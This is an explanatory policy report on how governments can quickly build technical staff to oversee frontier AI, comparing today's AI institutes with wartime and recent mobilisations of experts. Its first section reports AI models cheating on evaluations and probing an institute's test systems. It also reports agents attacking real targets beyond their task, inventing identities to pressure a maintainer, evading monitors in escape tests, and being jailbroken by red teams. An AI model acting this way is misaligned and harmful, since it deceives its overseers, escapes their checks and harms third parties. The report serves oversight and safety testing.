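# How governments can quickly build in-house technical capacity to oversee frontier AI

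## What does overseeing frontier AI require, and what expertise do governments have now?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and these companies also employ most of the people who understand the models in detail. Governments worry about frontier AI because it can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and because AI agents (models that use software tools and work through long tasks by themselves) sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for. To check such systems, a government needs in-house technical capacity, meaning staff under its own direction who can test a model and judge a company's claims about it without relying on the company.

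Three public bodies matter most here. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US body, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. It was called CAISI from June 2025 until the latest change in 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

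### What the work consists of

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. For a government's own staff, this means building and running tests, attacking safeguards, reading what companies write about safety, working out what caused failures, and explaining all of it to ministers.

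Most of the effort goes into evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To test hacking skill, for example, engineers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and hide a piece of protected data in it. They place the model in a sandbox (a machine walled off from their other systems), give it ordinary software tools, tell it to find the data and leave it to work for many steps. One of UK AISI's ranges reproduces a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a newer range with no deliberately planted way in, where the model has to find its own route into a network whose design had already gone through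 a security review. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it.

A score from such a test means little until somebody has checked how the model got it. Performance depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, so a careless set-up can make a dangerous model look weak. A tight cap on computing power has a similar effect. The AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changed how hard a task the agents could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. Cheating by the model also distorts scores, usually upwards, and the institute's staff found it in every one of their cyber capability evaluations. In one case, which the institute described in July 2026, a test had a configuration error and no possible solution, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Finding such problems requires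 reading transcripts, the full record of what a model wrote and did. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger American centre, estimates that this means reading hundreds of pages.

Overseeing frontier AI takes machine-learning researchers, software and security engineers, and people who know the dangers being tested, such as experienced hackers for the cyber tests and chemists or biologists for the weapons tests. The Institute for Progress expects the American centre to develop its weapons evaluations jointly with agencies that already have the knowledge, such as the Department of Energy. Testers need access to the model before its public release, with the company's filters switched off so they can measure the most the model can do. They also need a lot of computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with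 faster releases and soaring compute costs.

The Institute for Progress assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates, so a centre could hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. UK AISI's experience makes this doubtful, at least for tests of hacking ability. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became only the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations. By December, two models had solved the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built. A government that moves its test builders to other work once the first tests are finished will soon have tests that every new model passes.

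Testing safeguards takes different skills, because the filters stay on and the tester tries to get past them. Xander Davies leads UK AISI's red team, a group that plays the attacker. The New York Times watched his colleagues use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for a biological weapon, which it had at first refused to do. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, which is slow by past standards. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though every system remained open to some form of bypass. Testers need only modest access,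 since they work on something close to the public product, but they do need a working relationship with the company's engineers, who fix the weakness and send the new version back for another attempt.

Companies also write a great deal about the safety of their models, and governments need staff who can review it as sceptical peers. Some of it takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. If a company reports that its model failed a set of hacking tests, a good reviewer asks how much computing power the model had, how much work went into the scaffolding, whether the filters were on, and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. People who have run such tests know to ask these questions, but they need unpublished documents to answer them. This is a problem for UK AISI, whose researchers receive no information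 about how companies train the leading models, according to The New York Times.

Investigating an incident requires all of these skills at once, and the fullest public example comes from UK AISI's own laboratory. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped the tests within an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs, first with automated scans of the transcripts and then by hand, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 runs they found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

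The cause took longer to establish. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test in simulation and reran the model. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Work like this requires security staff who can contain a breach and researchers who can design experiments around a model's reasoning. It also requires complete transcripts and continued use of the same model in the same configuration.

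The incident also revealed weaknesses at UK AISI. Its staff had given the agents open internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and had misconfigured some of the tasks. The institute conceded that it had not reconsidered the internet access quickly enough as models improved. Expert staff can cause damage if they work on weak infrastructure, so a government that hires in a hurry should also expect to spend money on secure test systems.

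Advising ministers is the least technical part of the job, and the other parts exist to support it. Policymakers want to know, for example, at what point a freely downloadable model becomes a biological risk, or whether a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor. The Institute for Progress argues that briefings on such questions are rare in Washington because there are too few experts, and that they tend to be general and sanitised. An adviser needs enough standing to give unwelcome answers and enough recent experience with model testing to know how far to trust the results. In Britain, Jade Leung is both chief technology officer of UK AISI and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

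### Why the companies' word is not enough

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created UK AISI, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." The companies can fairly reply that they do publish bad news about themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic disclosed that its own had broken into three organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But a government cannot tell from the outside what a disclosure leaves out, and no single company has much reason to test its rivals' models under the same conditions as its own.

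*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI study from December 2026 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), illustrates what in-house staff can add. Companies now commonly guard an AI agent with a monitor, often a second AI model, which reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons through a task), or both, and can block a harmful step. An agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it misbehaving. The team tracked the properties that monitorability depends on during their testing of frontier models before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

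The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when a tester asks them to. In simulations where testers told models to escape from weak sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. No other monitoring method can yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning.

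These results call for caution, partly because UK AISI had forecast the erosion in May and its staff therefore knew what they were looking for. The models in the escape tests were also told to escape, so the tests measure ability and give little evidence of inclination. Even so, the finding bears directly on any assurance a company might give a minister that it watches what its agents are thinking. To judge how far to rely on that assurance, the minister needs someone who has tested several companies' models over time.

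The same is true of comparisons between models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated hacking tests that the institute's staff ran on OpenAI's model before its public release. The model attacked targets outside the task more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues found faults similar to those of Mythos 5 in models from other companies, which makes the July incident harder to dismiss as one firm's bad luck.

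All of this depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate. UK AISI gets models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Apollo Research (2026), a private safety laboratory, describes outside evaluators' access in general as voluntary. A company that disliked the findings could therefore stop sending models.

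### The three bodies in late 2026

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | 2023 | 24 January 2024 |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department; its tasks come from a non-binding White House plan | Commission decision; powers under the EU AI Act |
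| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's word | 145, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance |
| Budget | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | $10 million a year; request of $27 million for 2027 | Money from the general EU budget |
| Powers | None to regulate; tests models by agreement | Tests companies' models by agreement | Can demand documents and model access, order changes and impose fines |

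UK AISI has the strongest staff of the three. It had just over 30 researchers in its technical team in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, by its own account. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, but it cannot order companies to do anything.

The EU AI Office is in nearly the opposite position. The Commission set it up by a decision in January 2024, before the AI Act was in force (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026), and its powers over the makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can require information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).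 It may also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and the Commission can bar a company's products from the EU market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

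Counts of the staff behind these powers vary. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) later reported the more exact figures in the table, which came from a Commission official. McNeil wrote at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so it is safer to leave them out of the total.

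The EU AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but these advisers don't run tests every week. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. That is more people than the whole office employs now.

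CAISI has fewer staff than UK AISI and lacks the EU's legal powers. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, refocused it on national security risks and foreign models. It can do serious work. In July 2026, it and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But its leadership has been unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that one director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

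Published figures for the American centre's budget differ because they cover different funding. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which is the regular appropriation from Congress, and calls this about an eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress counts about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Both that fiscal year and the loan period ended in September. A third figure, $27 million, is the president's request for 2027, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for expansion. The centre can't spend that money until Congress approves it, and it would still be less than a third of what Britain spends. The Institute for Progress estimates that a centre able to do all its assigned work would cost $84 million.

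### The spring of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards. The two models marked a jump in what AI could do in a large cyberattack without human help. According to the Institute for Progress, the American government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily assembled a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks into an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release of Mythos, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to it. The think tank uses these events to argue for a bigger budget for the centre, but they are specific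 and hard to interpret as signs of readiness.

The EU had no right to see Mythos either, since access would become compulsory only in August. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Its staff could move that fast because they had already built two cyber ranges, tested seven earlier models on them, and agreed terms of access with the company.

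More money in April would not have given Washington the same thing by May. States have faced this kind of shortage before, in wars and other emergencies, and have met it by mobilisation, which means quickly bringing outside experts into government work. Mobilising AI experts faces five obstacles. Hiring is the most obvious, because there are few candidates and most of them work for the companies the government wants to check. Pay is another. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join. Recruits may also need a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, and they must wait for a background investigation before they can get one.

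The other two obstacles, secrecy and control, remain after governments hire experts. Secrecy can cut experts off from colleagues whose criticism would improve their work, and CAISSI has already stopped publishing its research. Control is difficult because experts may have conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a company they test or hoping to work there again, and because the politicians in charge may prefer a convenient finding to a correct one. Critics of CAISSI already raise the concern about politicians, now that the White House can contact its staff informally.

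## Which past mobilisations of outside scientists are comparable, and how close is the comparison?

The best-known mobilisations of outside experts come from the Second World War. Two recent ones, the repair of the American government website HealthCare.gov in 2013 and Britain's purchase of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, look more like AI oversight because they involved private companies more closely. To avoid judging from successes alone, this section also considers the Naval Consulting Board of the First World War, which produced almost nothing for the war despite having Thomas Edison and strong political backing.

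### The wartime programmes

In June 1940 the United States was still at peace, but the fall of France had persuaded a group of senior scientists that the country would soon be at war and had few modern weapons. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body, met President Franklin Roosevelt on 12 June and proposed a committee to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. Roosevelt agreed, and the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) formally existed by 27 June. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), it began with eight people, all committee members: Bush, the heads of MIT, Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences, a physicist from Caltech, the patent commissioner, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. The committee first met on 2 July and placed more than 200 research contracts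 over the following year.

In June 1941 Roosevelt absorbed the committee into a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). OSRD could develop devices as well as research them, covered medicine too, and received its funding directly from Congress. At its peak it had about 1,500 personnel, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees. Tens of thousands of scientists did the research under contract, mostly while still employed by universities and companies. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, put spending at $6.2 million in the first fiscal year and $167.5 million in the year to June 1945. The total was over $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices.

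Radar, the largest programme, illustrates the pace. In the autumn of 1940 a British delegation brought the cavity magnetron to the United States, and the American radar programme came to depend on it. Research began at MIT on 10 November with about 20 scientists, several months before the contract was final. By January they were testing radar sets on MIT rooftops, and the laboratory eventually grew to about 4,000 people.

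By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD's research involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, going by a standard directory of scientists. These figures come from Irvin Stewart, who helped run the agency and then wrote its administrative history. Gross and Sampat warn that participants' accounts may reflect their own policy agendas, and "involved" could mean anything from full-time work to occasional advice. Even if the figures are considerably inflated, OSRD had reached most of the country's top physicists before the United States entered the war.

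The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, grew out of OSRD and started badly. In 1939 Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the NDRC took over the committee a year later. According to *Industrializing a small field*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, British scientists worked out that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium, not the tons estimated earlier. They sent a report to Briggs, who put it in his safe and told nobody. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to America and pressed the case in person.

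Vannevar Bush, head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), won Roosevelt's approval for a bigger effort in October 1941. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so OSRD paid for several, and by May 1942 none of the five methods was clearly ahead. Scientists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. OSRD handed its fission work to the Army on 1 May 1943, after placing over 100 contracts worth $19 million, and the first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945. The Army's project was much larger. It cost about $2 billion and had roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran plants. The project's reputation for speed rests on what happened after October 1941. For the two years before that, the United States had the physicists and a committee, but the committee moved slowly.

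Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, brought experts onto the government's staff. Before the Government Code and Cypher School moved there in August 1939, it had arranged for academics to join if war broke out. The Cambridge mathematician Alan Turing reported for duty on 4 September, the day after Britain declared war. The school had fewer than 200 staff when the war began and around 9,000 by early 1945, most of them women and many from the armed services.

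### Two recent cases

HealthCare.gov, the website on which Americans buy health insurance under the 2010 reform, barely worked when it opened in October 2013. On 11 October Todd Park, the president's chief technology officer, phoned engineers he trusted, according to Time's *Obama's Trauma Team*. A week later six people met at the White House, and a seventh, Mikey Dickerson of Google, joined them by speakerphone later that day. Smith (2023), who was one of the six, recalls that four of the seven came from outside government. Time reported that several recruits expected to stay a few days but stayed eight to ten weeks.

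By the end of the first enrolment period in March 2014, 8 million people had signed up for insurance, 5.3 million of them through the site, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov*. The seven people were not solely responsible for this, since the contractors who had built the site also worked on the repairs. But the rescue persuaded the White House to keep such a team, and in August 2014 it created the US Digital Service, led by Dickerson. The service had more than 150 people by June 2016, according to a biography of Dickerson published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2016).

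The British government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it feared that the civil service did not know enough to secure a vaccine quickly. Its first chair was Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies. In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she describes a call on 6 May 2020 in which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, gave her three objectives and stressed speed. By December the taskforce had 201.7 full-time-equivalent staff, 79.9 of them from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020).

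The taskforce started with about 190 vaccines in development worldwide. Its staff ruled out those that could not enter clinical trials in 2020, cut the list to 23, and began detailed checks on 12. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* dates the first deal, for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, to 17 May and the last of seven outline agreements to mid-November. The medicines regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, and the first patient received it on 8 December. Some of the money went on things that turned out not to be needed, including £127 million on a manufacturing centre in Essex that never had to make a Covid vaccine.

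The UK later used the Vaccine Taskforce as the model for an AI taskforce. In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described it as modelled on the success of the Vaccine Taskforce, although ministers then wanted it to promote the use of AI as well as its safety. In June they appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it and made safety research its priority. They promised him a direct line to the prime minister and, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. The AI taskforce became UK AISI, now the best-staffed AI testing body in the world, later that year. This is some evidence that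 the model transfers to AI oversight, though from only one country.

### The Naval Consulting Board

Josephus Daniels, the US secretary of the Navy, created the Naval Consulting Board with the inventor Thomas Edison in July 1915. Engineering societies chose most of the other members. At its first meeting, on 7 October 1915, the board set up fifteen subcommittees on subjects such as submarines, mines and explosives. One of its main jobs was to screen ideas from the public.

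Sources disagree on how many ideas the board received. The National Park Service counts approximately 11,000, while the U.S. Navy gives more than 110,000, and the tenfold gap suggests that one figure may contain a typing error. By the Park Service's account, the board referred only 110 ideas to a subcommittee, and one went into production during the war, a mock pilot's seat called the Ruggles Orientator that turned in every direction. The board's more lasting legacy was a permanent Navy research laboratory, which opened in 1923.

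The Edison Papers' *Naval Consulting Board* suggests that the board was most successful in serving Daniels's political aims. He hoped that an alliance with Edison, a lifelong Republican, would help re-elect President Woodrow Wilson in 1916, and it may have done so. A government can get the same benefit from appointing a celebrated expert to an AI body, even if the body never checks a model.

OSRD attracted the same sort of mail. Kline and Dexter (2016), in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, found six inventors who offered it a death ray between 1940 and 1943. OSRD also had bad ideas from official sources, including a glowing balloon meant to terrify Japanese soldiers, which it abandoned after months of work. But it did not depend on the mail for its projects. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began where civilian specialists met military officers who knew the problem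 in the field. The other body's failure shows that eminent people and a minister's support are not enough. It can't prove that contact between specialists and officers made the difference, since the two bodies worked in different wars with very different budgets.

### OSRD or the Manhattan Project?

Gross and Sampat think OSRD is often a better model than the Manhattan Project, which people usually cite when they want a government to move fast on a technical problem. The Manhattan Project had one technical goal and one customer, while OSRD worked on dozens of problems at once for the Army, the Navy and allied governments, and adapted its approach to each problem. It concentrated radar research in a single large laboratory because the parts of a radar system depend on one another. It spread the search for malaria drugs across many firms and universities because separate teams could test the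 thousands of chemical compounds. A central staff set priorities and tracked all the work, while other people did the research.

Gross and Sampat use the pandemic to show what a narrow model leaves out. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, was inspired by the Manhattan Project and delivered vaccines. But in a shorter piece they point out that there was no equivalent for diagnostic tests, treatments, contact tracing or safety in schools, and that nobody at the centre was sorting good evidence from bad. They also see an advantage in a new agency. OSRD could invent its own procedures, whereas in 2020 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, struggled to adapt its existing ones to a new problem.

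AI oversight looks more like OSRD's situation on this point, because it covers several unrelated dangers and its findings go to ministers, security agencies and the companies' own engineers. A crash programme with a single goal, such as one definitive test for dangerous models, would fit badly because new models soon make old tests outdated. Bletchley Park is a closer comparison for doing the work in-house, since OSRD hired others to do nearly all of its research.

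Gross and Sampat put several limits on their argument. They think the model best suits acute crises, in which losses mount quickly if nobody contains the problem. OSRD's main customer was a military that could order its people to use the results, but private firms and individuals have to act on the solutions to a pandemic or climate change. Politics was less fractured in the 1940s, and OSRD had an effectively unlimited budget. Bush also urged caution about using wartime methods in peacetime.

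Another limit they identify is that research ability is now spread over thousands of firms and hundreds of universities, which makes central direction harder than it was in 1940. The reverse is true of frontier AI, where much of the ability is in a handful of companies. A government has fewer organisations to approach than Bush had, but they have less reason to cooperate.

### Where AI oversight differs

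In most of the successful cases the state was buying something. Bletchley Park was the exception, and there the state did the work itself.

| Case | Where the experts came from | The state's leverage over companies | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | Mostly universities | Paid for research and bought the products | Devices and drugs that worked in the field |
| Manhattan Project | Universities, then industrial contractors as well | Paid for the whole project | A working bomb |
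| Bletchley Park | Universities and the armed services | Little needed | Readable enemy messages |
| HealthCare.gov | Technology companies and government | Owned the site and paid the contractors | A working website |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Civil service, drug industry, universities | A large buyer with cash in advance | Approved vaccines, delivered early |
| AI oversight | Largely AI companies and universities | Voluntary agreements in Britain and America; legal powers in the EU | Dangers found, and safe models correctly cleared |

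A government can ask more of a company that wants its business. The American armed forces had bought over $3 billion of radar by 1945, so manufacturers had a strong reason to let OSRD's scientists into their factories. Even then, companies bargained hard, and several refused to sign the NDRC's first contracts because of the patent terms. An AI company has less to gain from cooperating because it gets most of its money from investors and private customers. If a government tester finds a serious fault in its new model, the company may lose weeks of sales without getting a government order in return.

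Like AI testers, the vaccine taskforce's staff had to judge companies' claims about products that the companies understood better. They asked for trial data and manufacturing plans. The National Audit Office records that some companies answered more quickly than others and a minority did not answer at all, even though Britain was offering contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds. A testing body that buys nothing has less leverage and should expect more companies not to answer.

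The taskforce also left decisions about vaccine safety to the medicines regulator, a permanent agency with its own staff. Every manufacturer needed the regulator's approval before its vaccine could go into general use. Outside experts helped the British state buy vaccines, and career officials checked them. AI oversight mainly involves checking products rather than buying them. Hogarth's taskforce took its speed and informal authority from the Vaccine Taskforce, but it had no power like the regulator's to withhold approval, and neither does UK AISI today.

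The supply of experts was different too. OSRD's ten largest university contractors received 61.5 per cent of its research money and its ten largest company contractors 12.5 per cent, by Gross and Sampat's count. No rival employer was offering university physicists very high pay for the same skills, and with more than 10 million Americans conscripted, nearly all of these physicists had friends or relatives in uniform. Government laboratories had lost staff to industry before the war. Around 1920, private employers paid close to twice what the National Bureau of Standards could offer at every level, according to *The Tide of Commerce and Industry*, NIST's history of the bureau. But many of UK AISI's staff accepted a much larger pay gap than that.

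The last difference is that OSRD aimed to build equipment, while an AI testing body aims to find dangerous abilities in models. People can see when a radar set fails to detect an aircraft, but a test that misses a dangerous ability produces the same result as a test of a harmless model. Politicians can therefore fund a weak testing body for years without noticing that it is weak, and a strong one may have little to show for its best work except that a problem never reached the public.

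This contrast is real but limited, because OSRD also did a good deal of testing. Its penicillin programme came close to independent evaluation. Drug companies paid for their own production and let OSRD's medical committee organise the clinical tests. They supplied the drug free at first and later at cost. A panel of outside specialists distributed it to hospitals, which paid nothing and sent back detailed case reports. The panel then analysed the results for more than 10,000 patients.

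In the malaria programme, more than 100 firms and institutions contributed information on chemical compounds, and OSRD supported research on over 14,000 of these in animals and 80 in humans. Many of the companies had no formal contract and took part only because they could submit their data in confidence. The programme's leader wanted to protect that confidentiality and argued at length with Bush, who wanted more disclosure. UK AISI depends on a similar voluntary arrangement. The crucial difference is that the drug companies wanted the tests, because a good result would open a huge market and none of them could sell much on its own claims alone.

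### What the cases have in common

A defender of the comparison could reply that most of these differences concern the companies, while the difficulties of mobilisation lie mainly inside the state. Governments face problems with hiring, secrecy, conflicts of interest and control whatever the experts are brought in to do, and all of these problems appear in the historical record. OSRD restricted what its divisions could tell one another for security reasons. The Naval Research Laboratory treated the NDRC as a competitor, and Bush had to win over other parts of the Navy to get round it. In the Vaccine Taskforce, 38 people had registered at least one conflict of interest by December 2020. Its chair reported to the prime minister rather than to either of the departments involved, and someone else was responsible for the taskforce's performance.

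The historical cases are good evidence about hiring, vetting and control, because human resources rules and rivalries between agencies do not depend much on whether the recruit builds radar or attacks a chatbot's safeguards. They do not show how to gain access to an unwilling company's main product, because none of these programmes had to do so. A government that needs this power will have to pass a law, using medicines regulation or the EU's AI Act as a model.

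The past cases are only partly comparable on pay. The wartime agencies show that experts will accept disruption for a cause they believe in, and UK AISI's recruits have done so without a war. But no earlier programme had to keep its staff for years while competing with such large offers, so the past cases provide little evidence of how long that willingness lasts.

### Lessons that survive the differences

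Starting early mattered in every case where the experts had to build something new. The NDRC was set up more than 17 months before the United States entered the war, when, according to Gross and Sampat, most Americans knew of the war in Europe only from newspaper headlines. Bletchley Park had its list of academics before the fighting began. The two recent programmes succeeded despite starting after their emergencies had begun, but both could build on existing work. The HealthCare.gov engineers repaired a site that already existed, and the Vaccine Taskforce chose among vaccines that others were already developing. An AI testing body has to make its own tests and secure computers first. UK AISI had done this work before Mythos appeared, and the US government could not make up the missing years by spending more.

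A small group can start the work. Eight people began the NDRC and seven began the HealthCare.gov rescue, and in both cases the leader could go straight to the White House. The Vaccine Taskforce had similar access and got its spending approved faster, because its department cut the time for major investment decisions from four weeks to between seven and nine days. The uranium committee was also small, and the president himself had appointed it, but until late 1941 it had no leader who pushed the work forward. Giving experts access to the top is therefore not enough, and a government should be ready to replace a well-connected chair who holds back bad news.

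The cases also suggest that it is better to seek people out than to wait for them to apply. *Industrializing a small field* argues that funders of AI safety research mostly invite applications, when they should approach senior academics and ask what it would take for them to change subject. The contrast between what Edison received by post and Bush's recruiting supports this argument, as does Park's telephone call.

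Finally, experts do better work when they sit close to the people who will use it. OSRD began sending scientists to the front with its new devices after military testers misused them or drew the wrong conclusions from trials. In the summer of 2020, Public Health England, which had long run vaccination programmes, complained that the Vaccine Taskforce's senior boards lacked people with that experience, who gained a regular seat only in September. For AI, the users include the agencies that defend hospitals, banks and power grids. Even an excellent evaluation of Mythos could have done little for the American cyber defence agency while the agency had no access to the model.

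## Should the experts be employed by the government, borrowed or hired by contract?

OSRD and Bletchley Park are the wartime bodies that most resemble AI oversight. OSRD hired its experts mostly by contract, while Bletchley Park employed them as government staff. UK AISI, like Bletchley Park, employs its experts directly, while CAISSI has far fewer staff and develops some of its tests with outside partners. Governments can also borrow experts for a few weeks or months, rely on auditors hired by the AI companies, or give part of the work to AI agents.

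### How OSRD's contract worked

The NDRC, which later became part of OSRD, decided at its first meeting in July 1940 to contract research out. Gross and Sampat call this a radical move for its time. Earlier attempts at large-scale government support for research had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability, and it took the threat of war to settle the matter. Contracting also saved time because universities and companies already had laboratories and research teams. The NDRC preferred contractors that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment.

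Ideas came from the committee's own specialist sections, the armed services or an Allied government. A section turned an idea into a short proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. A project could pass review within a week, and Bush could approve urgent requests immediately. The NDRC then sent the contractor a letter of intent so that work could begin, and contractors nearly always started weeks or months before they signed a contract.

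An NDRC contract stated the problem in general terms. The contractor agreed to study it and report the findings by a set date, but could choose the method. Contracts were short, six months for example, and both sides understood that the NDRC would extend them if the work was going well. The government was in effect paying for research, with no guarantee of a finished device, so it could back promising ideas that might fail.

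It also paid overheads (the general running costs that a project adds to) on top of direct research expenses, to make it worthwhile for universities and firms to lend their best people. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) gives the rates as 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms.

Patents caused more trouble because the NDRC's first patent clause gave the committee alone the power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign. The NDRC was asking them to lend their best researchers at cost, often for work close to their own products that drew on know-how they had spent years and large sums developing. An invention made under contract might be a small change to something the firm already had, but under the clause the government could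 stop the firm from using the invention in its own business and license it to a competitor.

After long negotiations the NDRC wrote a second version, known as the long form. It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government a permanent, free licence to use it for defence. The NDRC had wanted the licence to cover all government uses but failed to get this. Contractors had to report every invention, and the government could patent any that they chose not to.

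OSRD gave up ownership to firms that brought their own know-how. It kept ownership, under the original clause (now called the short form), where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training, as at MIT's radar laboratory. The short form also covered medical research, where patenting was already frowned upon. The atomic contracts began on the long form, but OSRD moved them to the short form once it was clear that the work might produce a bomb.

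A contract this loose is safe only if the buyer can judge the work. OSRD could, because leading civilian scientists ran its research divisions, defined the problems and chose the contractors. For medical research, more than thirty committees of specialists reviewed proposals, and OSRD usually followed their advice. This let a relatively small central staff manage over 2,500 contracts.

### Staff in London, partners in Washington

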